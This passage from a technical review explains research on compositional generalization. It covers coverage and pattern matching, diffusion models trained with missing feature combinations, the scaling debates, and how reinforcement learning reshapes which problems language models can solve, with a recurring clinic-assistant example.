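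Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, generalize the argument about interchangeable rows into a definition. Two fragments of input are functionally k-equivalent if the training data contains both in at least k shared contexts and the outputs agree in every shared context. In the grid above, "0, 1" and "1, 0" are equivalent with k = 1, because they share one context. A larger k requires more evidence, which matters because two fragments can agree once by coincidence.

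A learner can then reach a new input by starting from a training example and repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. Chang and colleagues call the set of reachable inputs the "coverage" of the data, not the share of combinations seen in training. They define pattern matching as generalization inside this set. A learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for answering inputs outside it.

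The researchers tested this with two-step tasks. A first lookup table turns two symbols into an intermediate symbol, and a second table turns that symbol and a third input symbol into the answer. The tables are random, so a model can't exploit regularities such as symmetry. With 50 symbols there are 125,000 possible inputs. For about 61,000 of them, both required lookups appear somewhere in the training data, so these inputs would normally count as in-domain.

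A training set of 5,000 examples made every in-domain test case reachable at k = 1, but language models trained from scratch needed around 20,000 before they suddenly began to get all of those cases right. Even with 10,000 examples, they learned cases with many shared contexts much faster than cases with few. Accuracy on unreachable cases stayed at chance, about one in 50.

Chang and colleagues also prove how the requirement grows. For n symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that needs k shared contexts requires about

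n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

training examples to get every in-domain case right. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 for large k. The experiments gave an exponent of 2.26, which barely changed with model size. This means that doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data requirement by about 4.8. The number of possible inputs goes up eightfold, so the necessary share of combinations falls, but the absolute amount of data rises quickly.

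Some tasks are much harder for this kind of learner. In one variant, the second symbol is a direct input to both lookups. Two pairs of symbols with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share the second symbol, which leaves far fewer possible swaps. Models trained on 50,000 examples, most of the in-domain cases, still failed to generalize fully in the usual training time. Writing out the intermediate step helped but did not remove the problem. Rules with exceptions may have a similar structure, since the subject of a question to the allergy clinic's assistant affects both whether the dietitian rule applies and what the ordinary answer would be.

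Real language has regularities that the random tables lack, and a model might use them to go beyond the reachable set. Chang and colleagues mention general properties of an operation, such as symmetry, and the reuse of one operation in several places. This matters for instructions that contain negation, for example. A model that has learned negation as an operation can work out what "not" does to a statement outside the reachable set, while a pure pattern matcher cannot, even if it has seen "not" applied to many other statements.

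### Reasoning as a set of reusable modules

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to written reasoning in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. They describe a worked solution as the product of hidden choices among two kinds of modules, skills and routing mechanisms. Skills are local operations, such as substituting an expression into an equation. Routing mechanisms determine which earlier result the next step uses.

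Their first theorem gives conditions under which the text of solutions determines the modules, up to relabelling. Among other things, only a few choices may be plausible in any given context, and each choice has to leave a recognizable sign in the text. For example, if the line after 2(x + 3) = 14 is x + 3 = 7, the writer evidently chose to divide first. If the training solutions show only one standard way of solving each problem, a skill and a routing choice may always appear together, and then it's impossible to tell from the solutions whether they are two modules or one.

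The second theorem concerns new combinations of modules. A new problem may require combining two modules for the first time, so knowing each one separately is not enough. For each new pairing, the theorem requires a "local witness": training must have included a compatible choice at that point, but need not have included the whole combination.

An experiment with string-editing tasks supports the emphasis on practising modules in combination. Kong and colleagues took a model trained on three-step solutions and gave it extra practice through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Its accuracy on new four-step tasks was 4.8% before the practice, 14.8% after practising single modules, and 42.6% after practising three-step combinations. These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm its assumptions, because the tasks are artificial and the theorem concerns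 ideal recovery of the modules.

Training on rules about billing or appointments could provide the local witness for the clinic's rule if the model has a general module for letting a rule override its usual answer, but not if it has learned a separate habit for each subject.

### Whether a trained network has the required structure

These theorems show that a model can succeed on unseen combinations, and that it will under stated conditions. For a large commercial model, it is rarely possible to know whether those conditions hold. The user doesn't know which combinations the training data covered, the model never fits that data perfectly, and nobody has written down the composition function for ordinary requests. A modular design doesn't guarantee success either. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) cites earlier work in which modular networks failed because their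 modules did not separate the parts of the task.

Li stresses that "does not provably generalize" is different from "provably does not generalize", since a network could in principle have the right parameters by luck. A more ordinary possibility is that its training favoured the right solution for reasons no theorem covers.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what success on missing combinations would imply about a network's internal representation. They study networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, from which simple linear classifiers read off each concept. Suppose that classifiers trained on any of certain small sets of combinations get every other combination right, and that their predicted probabilities don't depend on which set was used. For concepts with two values each,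 and under standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that the representation must then be additive, even though the pictures themselves are not. The list of numbers must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changes to different concepts must point in perpendicular directions.

Researchers can measure this additive structure. Uselis and colleagues found it only in part in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and in DINO, which learns from pictures alone. Models with more of it tended to do better on unseen combinations. The structure is therefore useful evidence, but a partly additive network may get one missing combination right and another wrong. The result is also about recognizing concepts in pictures, not following instructions.

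A comparable check on the clinic's assistant would test whether it represents "a rule sends this question to a person" the same way for recipe questions as for billing questions.

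## Image models trained with some combinations left out

Researchers can test whether a network can produce combinations it never saw in training by creating a set of simple pictures, leaving some combinations out, and training a model from scratch on the rest. Most of these experiments use conditional diffusion models, which also underlie many text-to-image generators.

In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and a description of the original, known as the condition. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often over hundreds of steps. The condition is an input at every step, so changing it from "red circle" to "green star" changes every prediction and leads to a different picture. Up to a scaling factor, the predicted noise gives the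 score, the direction of change that makes the noisy picture more probable under the condition. For a combination left out of training, the network has to produce scores for a condition it was never given.

### Single features inside and outside the training range

Sethi and colleagues call their grid experiments the Visual Generative Lab. The lab covers six features: size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. Its standard model is small, with about 22 million parameters. The model receives exact numbers or category labels instead of sentences, so unfamiliar wording cannot cause a failure. Simple image-processing rules measure each picture. For example, a circle passes if its radius is within about 5% of the requested radius.

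Sethi and colleagues first trained models on one feature at a time, with 10,000 images each:

| Feature | Training range | Seen values | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 100% | not applicable | 52.5% |

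The extrapolation figures depend on how far outside the training range the test goes. For size, the test used radii of 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels. In all three training runs, the model got most circles right at a radius of 24 and failed from 27 onwards, so a test that stopped earlier would have given a higher average. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels failed above 18, so the limit isn't a fixed maximum size.

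How well a model draws objects at rotations missing from its training data can depend heavily on chance. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and all ten were accurate throughout the range of angles in the training data. Outside that range, four were almost perfect, three made moderate errors, and three broke down near 0°, the angle furthest from the training data. One of those three drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. The training data was compatible with all of these behaviours, just as the hospital records were compatible with any recovery rate for severe patients. A developer who trained one model and tested it only inside the range could not have known how it would behave outside it.

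The task is probably easier with exact numbers than with words. In one run per feature, Sethi and colleagues replaced the number with a sentence stating it, encoded by the text half of CLIP. The size model still drew every training value correctly, but its interpolation accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3%.

### Coverage and the number of images

The lab's next experiments hold out combinations of two features. For colour and count, accuracy on held-out combinations was as follows:

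| Coverage | Colour correct | Count correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.9% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 37.7% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 97.4% |

Count accuracy stayed at about 38% until coverage passed 50%, and it varied greatly between runs at 25% coverage. Adding combinations in this experiment also added images, so the additional data could explain some of the improvement.

Sethi and colleagues therefore ran a version with the total fixed at 15,000 images, using four shapes and eight colours. Models trained on 8, 16 and 24 of the 32 shape-colour combinations got both features right in 38%, 90% and 100% of held-out cases, respectively. Accuracy rose even though the number of images per combination fell from 1,875 to 625. Adding images without adding combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

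Accuracy on held-out combinations may depend more on how many colours each shape appears in during training than on the percentage of possible combinations included. Sethi and colleagues varied the number of shapes and colours, and found that held-out accuracy was around 40% with an average of two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and always 100% with six or more. The one model trained on a grid of eight shapes and 16 colours got every held-out combination right with four colours per shape, which is only 25% of the combinations. However, there were only twelve settings, and the total number of combinations predicted accuracy almost as well.

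If effects are additive, the theoretical minimum is 11 linked cells, which determine all 32. The models trained on eight cells were below that minimum, because each colour had appeared in only one shape. In a separate experiment with 11 cells, the models got shape right 93% of the time and colour 95%, but shape accuracy varied a lot between runs. The models got every held-out combination right in every run only with 24 cells, about twice the minimum. Colour and count also needed more than the minimum. That grid has 24 cells, since the training range for count was one to three, and its minimum is 8 + 3 − 1 = 10. Count accuracy was still poor with at least 12 cells and good with 18. The comparison is rough, because Sethi and colleagues chose the cells at random, and random cells do not always link every row and column.

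The benefit of coverage did not extend to combinations of shape and count. At 75% coverage, shape was correct in 10% of held-out cases and count in 46%. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The models kept objects apart in combinations they had trained on, so the merging is a failure to generalize, though a different one from drawing the wrong shape. The experiment is also a weak test of coverage because the grid had only 12 cells. After Sethi and colleagues added cells so that every value appeared in training, the nominal coverage levels of 25% and 50% became 50% and 58%.

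Accuracy on size and shape improved with coverage, but accuracy on size reached only 72%. One likely reason is that the two features interact, since a "radius" of 12 pixels produces a different outline for a triangle than for a circle. Two-thirds of the size errors were triangles of that radius, drawn about 8% too large.

### Failures that spread from one feature to another

A request may be unusual in one respect and ordinary in every other. Ideally, a model that cannot supply the unusual feature would still get the rest right. Sethi and colleagues tested this with a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together:

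| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

Asking for a size outside the training range affected only the size of the drawn object, but asking for a position outside the range also damaged the object's shape and size. These positions were only one step, or seven pixels, to the right of those in training. In 65% of the pictures with out-of-range positions, the model drew a malformed object that matched no shape.

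Two other runs, without colour, showed the same pattern, with shape accuracy of 20% and 60%. When Sethi and colleagues trained models on position and size alone, size accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 9% for out-of-range positions. These models had seen only a few widely spaced positions, so the effect may be weaker with denser data. Checking only the unusual feature of a request would miss these errors in the other features.

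### Scenes with several objects

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures in which a model has to keep track of more than one thing. The scenes contain rendered spheres and cubes, and each of the three tasks combines two properties with ten values each, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of combinations. The first task pairs the colour of a sphere with the colour of a cube, the second pairs a colour with a count from one to ten, and the third pairs a colour with the direction of one sphere from another. The researchers removed the combinations on 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals of the grid from training, so that every value still appeared equally often.

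Accuracy on the held-out combinations fell in all three tasks as more diagonals were missing. It fell least for colour pairs and most for directions. Larger training sets, up to 100,000 images, helped but did not prevent the decline. With half the grid missing, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and tended to draw one object too many or too few, but their errors in direction had no clear pattern.

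The models counted unreliably even for combinations in the training data, so their low counting scores on new combinations partly reflect the difficulty of counting. In a simpler experiment with 10,000 images and nothing held out, one model drew a single sphere correctly every time but drew ten spheres correctly only 44% of the time. The results for directions are better evidence of a problem with recombination, because the models handled the seen combinations well and failed on the new ones.

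If effects are additive, the theoretical minimum for this ten-by-ten grid is 19 linked cells. Removing eight diagonals leaves 20 cells that link every row and column, yet the models performed worst there. The minimum is therefore a poor guide to how a standard network will perform. It applies to an ideal learner with additivity built in, which an ordinary diffusion model lacks.

Features that seem similar can differ greatly in how hard they are to combine with others. Models in Sethi and colleagues' experiments combined colour with the position of a single object almost perfectly, even at 25% coverage, but in Jeong and colleagues' experiments, combining colour with the relative position of two objects was the hardest task. A model can place one object by following the coordinates in the request, but to follow a direction, it has to relate two parts of the picture to each other.

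Jeong and colleagues also tested whether their way of encoding the conditions caused the drop in accuracy. Replacing the encoder with one that represented the concepts more separately, or with CLIP's text encoder, helped somewhat, but accuracy still fell as more combinations were left out of training. It also fell for pairs of more realistic objects, such as laptops, dogs and couches. For unseen pairs, the model often drew just one object or got the second one wrong.

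### Combining predictions after training

A developer could also avoid giving the model an unfamiliar condition at all. The idea is to get separate predictions for "couch" and "painting" and then combine them while generating the picture. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, examine when this works. Their target distribution for pictures x with both objects is

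P(x | couch, painting) ∝ P(x | couch) × P(x | painting) / P(x | empty room).

Taking logarithms turns this into the rule for the four-cell table.

Two kinds of error can make the result wrong. The formula holds for clean pictures, but once noise is added, the sum of the separate scores is generally not the correct score. Feynman-Kac correction compensates by generating several candidates in parallel and repeatedly copying those that fit the formula best. The learned scores may also be wrong, particularly for pictures that rarely or never occurred in training, and the correction relies on those same scores.

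Soiffer and colleagues separated the two errors with points on a plane in place of pictures. One training condition spreads points widely from left to right, another spreads them widely up and down, and the target is widely spread in both directions. Points far out in both directions are rare under every training condition. The table gives the distance between the generated points and the true target, so lower is better:

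| Target and scores | No correction | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Target common in training, learned scores | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Target rare in training, learned scores | 0.85 | 2.83 |
| Target rare in training, exact scores | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Every point on the plane has a probability density above zero, so the target is identified. The correction recovers it when the scores are exact, but makes the result much worse when the scores are learned from 10,000 samples. The problem resembles near-violations of positivity in causal inference, where a few patients with very large weights dominate an estimate.

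The researchers found similar behaviour in pictures of rooms. When a couch and a second object often appeared together in training, the corrected method drew both. When they appeared together in only about 1.7% of the training pictures, the method occasionally drew a couch with a painting, but never a couch with a coffee table in the samples shown. Because the training data did include these pairs, rarity alone was enough to cause the failure.

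Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no technique applied only after training can efficiently solve the hardest of these cases for "vanilla" diffusion models, meaning standard models with no architecture or training step designed for new combinations. They have not proved the conjecture, and their exact results concern simple distributions like the one above. The conjecture also doesn't imply that a standard model will fail when conditioned directly on an unseen pair. Sethi and colleagues' models often succeeded at this after training on many other pairs.

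Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had more success after training in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, but they gave their method an example of the missing combination. One of their data sets contains handwritten digits in four colours on four backgrounds, and they held out 40 of the 160 combinations. Given one picture of a held-out combination, the method finds nearby typical pictures that the model already represents and merges them into a target for new samples. After a little extra training on those samples, the model scored 76% on a measure of how well its pictures matched the quality and variety of other real examples. Using the most similar trained combinations instead gave a score below 7%.

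On photographs of faces, the method scored only 25%, compared with 20% for a simple method that samples around the example picture. The digit result suggests that a model can contain much of what it needs to draw a missing combination. But the method needs an example picture, and people who ask for an unusual picture in words usually don't have one.

### Keeping each part of the prediction local

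A couch and a painting usually occupy separate parts of a room, while a couch and a coffee table compete for the same floor. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, shows why separate regions can help. Suppose that each condition cⱼ controls its own set of pixels Mⱼ, and that these sets don't overlap. If the regions are independent, the distribution of pictures is

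p(x | all conditions) = p(remaining pixels | no condition) × ∏ⱼ p(pixels in Mⱼ | cⱼ).

Bradley proves that this holds exactly when the model's score at each pixel in Mⱼ depends only on condition cⱼ and the other pixels in Mⱼ. Bradley calls such scores local conditional scores.

What each prediction depends on matters when a model trained on images with at most three objects is asked to place objects at nine locations. If the prediction around each location depends only on that location and the pixels nearby, its inputs resemble those in training, but if it depends on the whole set of locations, then every prediction in the picture uses a larger set than any the model was trained on.

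Bradley trained several models on pictures with one to three objects and then asked for more. The table gives the largest number up to which each model succeeded at least some of the time:

| Locations given to the model | Standard architecture | Architecture that enforces locality |
|---|---|---|
| All objects, marked on a grid | 7 | not tested |
| One object, marked on a grid | 2 | 9 |
| All objects, as a list | 3 | 9 |

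The model that reached seven had learned local scores without any special design, while the two weaker models had not. To test whether this was a coincidence, Bradley changed the architecture of the weaker models to enforce locality. For the model with one marked object, the limit rose from two objects to nine with the same training data and conditions. The training pictures therefore contained enough information for a different network to go far beyond them, even though the original network did not. The table only shows what the models could do "at least some of the time", which is a low bar, so it does not measure reliability.

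Many requests cannot meet the condition when it is applied to pixels. "Watercolour" affects every pixel, and a cat eating sushi has to touch it. Bradley extends the theorem to a network's internal features, where style and subject might be separate even though they overlap in the picture. The network must then learn both the right features and which parts of a request should affect them, which is harder than keeping nearby pixels together.

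### Training objectives and incomplete labels

The way a model is trained to produce its output also matters. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared a diffusion model with MaskGIT, which converts a picture into a grid of code numbers from a fixed list and learns by filling in hidden ones. MaskGIT's training gives no credit for a wrong code, even if it stands for almost the same patch of image as the right one. A diffusion model predicts continuous values, so a near miss is penalized less than a large error.

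In one test, the researchers trained both models on faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile, with two options for each. The training data included four of the eight combinations. Four is the smallest number that could determine the rest if the features' effects add together, because it takes one base case and one more for each feature. The diffusion model drew convincing faces for the missing combinations, while MaskGIT produced badly distorted ones.

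The two models differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed the differences one at a time, mainly using simple shapes. A diffusion model still generalized when the pictures were first converted to codes, and when it was trained to fill in hidden parts. A MaskGIT-like model improved greatly when it predicted continuous values instead of choosing from a list. Adding a second, continuous training objective to MaskGIT itself closed part of the gap. Farid and colleagues only speculate about why this works. A continuous objective is not enough by itself, because the models of Sethi and colleagues and of Jeong and colleagues had one too.

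Even with a continuous objective, the diffusion model typically failed on some of the missing combinations when the researchers randomly left each feature out of the training labels 10% of the time. This happened even though the test requests named every feature. Replacing exact values with coarse categories, such as "red" for a precise shade, also made results less stable. Real captions are coarse and leave out far more than a tenth of what a picture contains, so they are probably much worse for training than the labels in these experiments.

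Most language models learn by choosing the next token from a fixed list, so a similar weakness could affect them, but the evidence is thin. Farid and colleagues trained a language model on two rules for a card game separately, then tested it on both at once. It solved 12% of the problems when its intermediate reasoning was continuous and 5% when it reasoned in ordinary text. That experiment changed how the model reasoned, which is only loosely comparable to changing how an image model predicts its output.

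### From small worlds to large models

Experiments like these show that a standard network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on a new combination of familiar parts, and that a different architecture can succeed on the same data. Because the researchers choose which combinations to leave out, they can also measure the effect of adding them to the training data, which nobody can do for a commercial model with undisclosed data.

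The exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to models trained on large image collections. No collection could cover 75% of the combinations people might ask for. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three objects from 10,000 kinds, and LAION-2B has only two billion images. But common objects appear alongside thousands of others in such a collection, and the number of different things each part is combined with may matter more than the percentage of combinations covered. Researchers disagree about whether scale makes up for the missing combinations.

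To link the lab results to pre-trained models, Sethi and colleagues ran a small test in which they asked eight text-to-image models for plain red circles and arrows. The best, FLUX.2 klein, put circles in the right part of the picture 89% of the time and drew the right number 58% of the time. None of the models followed the requested size. When the requested diameter grew by ten units, the circle's diameter grew by less than one on average. This resembles the failures in the lab, but the cause may be different. The web has circles of many sizes, so the failure is more likely to come from captions that don't mention size than from combinations missing from the training data.

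Bradley looked inside SDXL, a large model, for the local structure that helped the small models. One prompt was for a horse in the middle of the picture, a dog on the left and a cat on the right, but each word had nearly the same influence everywhere Bradley measured it. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. Its internal features separated concepts such as animals and art styles to some degree, but this evidence is only suggestive because Bradley did not change the model to test whether the structure mattered.

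Bradley also tried a model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. It could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, although no training picture showed one. So models can produce new combinations outside synthetic worlds too, but this exploratory study was too small to estimate how often they succeed.

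## Whether more data, larger models or reinforcement learning fill the gaps

Researchers were testing networks on missing word combinations before text-to-image models were widely used. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a dataset that pairs short commands with actions, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. For one test, they kept the single word "jump" in training but removed every longer command that contained it. Recurrent networks, then a standard architecture for language, handled randomly chosen new commands almost perfectly but got almost none of the new "jump" commands right. CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), which Google researchers published in 2020, contains about 239,000 questions to translate into database queries. In its hardest tests, the training and test questions use each grammar rule about equally often but combine the rules as differently as possible.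 With about 100,000 training examples, a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) scored over 98% when the questions were divided at random between training and testing, but under 20% when the rule combinations differed strongly.

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, tested whether more data would close that gap. They trained on up to nearly 900,000 questions while keeping the model's size and the number of training steps fixed. Even a moderate difference in rule combinations between the training and test questions left the error rate about ten times as high as on a random split. However, errors on the harder splits were still falling at the largest data sizes, while errors on random splits had begun to level off at 100,000 to 300,000 examples. When the grammar had nearly twice as many rules, the error rate levelled off about three times as high. The study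 did not test whether a larger model would do better.

### More combinations or more examples

Two papers seem to disagree about scale. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that ordinary networks generalize to new combinations if the data and the network are large enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that more data is not enough.

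Redhardt and colleagues built artificial tasks out of modules, which are tables of numerical weights. Each task is the function made by adding a few modules together, each with its own strength. A standard fully connected network receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce the right output. The number of possible tasks grows very quickly, from 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 to about 906,000 ways to choose six out of 32, before counting the different strengths.

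Uselis and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, to name two features of a picture, such as its shape and colour. They could separately change the number of images, the number of possible values for each feature (n) and the number of different combinations in which each value appeared during training (k).

| | Redhardt and colleagues | Uselis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more combinations | The network explained 95% to 100% of the variance on held-out tasks with 16 modules, three per task | Accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most data sets once training included more than about 75% of combinations |
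| Effect of more examples of the same combinations | Not tested, because the supply of examples was unlimited | With up to four times as many images, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations |
| Effect of the network | Larger networks did better, given enough tasks | Switching to a transformer did not help |

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "data". Redhardt and colleagues scale data by adding distinct tasks, which Uselis and colleagues would call increasing diversity.

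Redhardt and colleagues also state that every module must appear somewhere in training and that no group of modules may appear only with each other. The second condition means that the filled cells of a grid must be linked. Generalization suffered when the training data violated either condition.

The experiment on quantity by Uselis and colleagues does not meet the second part of the condition. It used three values per feature, and each value appeared in only one combination, as if the training data contained only red circles, blue squares and green triangles. A network that uses only colour can classify every shape in that data correctly, and a million more red circles would not expose the mistake. The condition therefore predicts the failure, and the two papers agree on this point.

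Meeting the condition is not always enough. With three values and two combinations per value, training covers six of the nine possible combinations, and those six are linked. On the other three, the classifiers' accuracy at recognizing digits still fell by about 78%, although in another data set, accuracy at recognizing orientation fell by only 3%. Results improved when Uselis and colleagues added more values without adding images. Redhardt and colleagues also got worse results when there were few training tasks. In both papers, networks needed to see each part in many different combinations, more than the logical minimum.

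The papers also differ in the share of combinations needed, but comparing the percentages is misleading. If training includes only 1% of the ways to choose six modules out of 32, each module still appears in about 1,700 tasks. In a ten-by-ten grid with 75% of the cells filled, each value is paired with only seven or eight others. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also had an easier task in one respect, because the description specified which modules to use, whereas the classifiers had to identify shape and colour from pixels.

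Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can represent all the tasks in a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing every task would take exponentially more neurons. This may explain why large networks found the general solution, even though their extra capacity could have led them to memorize instead. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and why ordinary training finds it is an open question.

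Whether scale helps therefore depends on what the extra data contains. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never do. Redhardt and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. More web data probably adds some new combinations, but it adds far more of the common ones.

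### New sequences of familiar steps

For language models, it also matters whether a test combination is really new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small language models to transform a string of letters through a sequence of steps, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Some models learned to give only the final string (direct models), and others learned to write out every intermediate string too (step-by-step models).

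Different sequences of steps can compute the same function, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For example, sorting a word and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking the letter first and then sorting that one letter. They made one version of the task without this equivalence, in which each step swaps letters according to a random table. On that version, direct models got 0% of unseen sequences right at every length from two to six steps, while step-by-step models were almost perfect.

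In the version with ordinary steps, direct models got 4% right when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence was. The 4% figure depends on counting two sequences as equivalent if they agree on even 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required 95% agreement instead, accuracy on the supposedly new functions rose to 84%, because many near-equivalents were left in the test. A benchmark that only checks whether the sequence of steps is new can therefore greatly overstate a model's ability to recombine steps.

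Step-by-step models have a different weakness. Pruthi and colleagues use "module coverage" for how well the places where each step appears in training match the places where it appears in the test. This is not the same as coverage in the sense of the share of combinations seen. For sequences of k steps, they measure the mismatch in positions as

D = (1/k) × Σⱼ KL( P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ) ),

where Tⱼ is the step in position j and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D is zero if each step is equally common in each position in training and in the test. It is infinite if the test puts a step in a position where training never had it. A similar measure covers pairs of neighbouring steps. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew, for direct and step-by-step models alike. Writing out the reasoning helped the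 models to compute new functions, but it did not make them indifferent to where they had practised each step.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of real programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. The researchers do not claim that the equivalence between programs is the only cause, because real programs differ in many ways at once.

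The same problem can affect tests of instruction following. Suppose a developer trains the allergy clinic's assistant on "send recipe questions to the dietitian" and tests it on "the dietitian handles all questions about recipes". A good score would show only that the assistant can handle new wording.

### Probability zero and probability too small to sample

In reinforcement learning, unlike training on more examples, the model produces its own training material. With verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. But training can only reinforce a solution that the model finds in at least one attempt.

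At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out, every finite text that the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability too. This is true even if nothing like the text was in the training data. A combination can have probability zero in the data while the model's own probability of producing it is merely tiny. (Software that samples only from, say, the 20 most probable tokens does create true zeros.)

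In practice, a tiny probability can have the same effect as zero. If s is the probability that one attempt succeeds, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ:

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

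Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's empirical support as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once within a fixed number of attempts. Unlike the support of a distribution, this set depends on the number of attempts and partly on luck. If a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.04%, but we can't conclude that it is zero.

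Many developers use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the attempts at each problem with each other. If all of them fail or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. With G attempts, the chance that a problem teaches the model anything is

1 − sᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ.

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when the success rate s is one half, but 0.8% when s is 1 in 1,000 or 999 in 1,000. A behaviour the model almost never produces is therefore about as useless for training as one it has already mastered.

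### What models gain and lose

Wu and colleagues compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, the results were as follows:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Solved before and after | 2,388 |
| Solved only after reinforcement learning | 48 |
| Solved only before | 175 |
| Never solved | 793 |

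Losses outnumbered gains in every model they tested, though both numbers were small for the models with 14 billion parameters. Some turnover would occur by chance, since a model that rarely answers a question correctly may produce a correct answer in the first test and none in the second. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 175 losses and 48 gains.

The same training made models much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, though both the original and trained models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% of questions on a single attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts, however, the trained model solved 30% and the original 40%. Wu and colleagues conclude that current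 reinforcement learning mainly makes models more likely to find solutions they could already reach.

This conclusion partly depends on what counts as a success. The checker often tests only the final answer, so a model may get it right by luck in thousands of attempts. Answers in the American competition AIME, one of the tests used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Some of the questions that a model "lost" may be ones it had only answered by luck.

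Another comparison suggests that the loss comes from the training method rather than the starting model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on written solutions. With 256 attempts per question on the Minerva benchmark, the original model solved 63% of the questions, the fine-tuned model 67%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning 55%. With a single attempt, the reinforcement learning model solved 41% and the fine-tuned model 36%. Written solutions can include material that the model would almost never have produced itself.

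### How one reward can narrow another ability

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found a similar pattern when they trained models on mathematics by reinforcement learning and then tested them on following instructions. The test, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Qwen3-8B-Base became 6.5 percentage points more likely to follow the instructions on a single attempt, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. A second model and a second benchmark showed the same pattern.

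On prompts where results had been mixed, the model now obeyed the instruction either every time or never. The average improved for a user who reads only one answer. A developer who wants to train the model on instructions later is worse off, because more prompts produce no successes to reward. The average is also of little use to an organization that depends on one particular instruction, which may be among those the model now never obeys.

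Training in the other direction caused larger problems. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models for following instructions, the models began answering math problems immediately instead of working through them step by step, and they solved fewer problems even with repeated attempts. The researchers traced much of this to the first few tokens of the response. When they forced the model to start with step-by-step work, its success rate rose again, so it still had the ability but rarely began in a way that used it.

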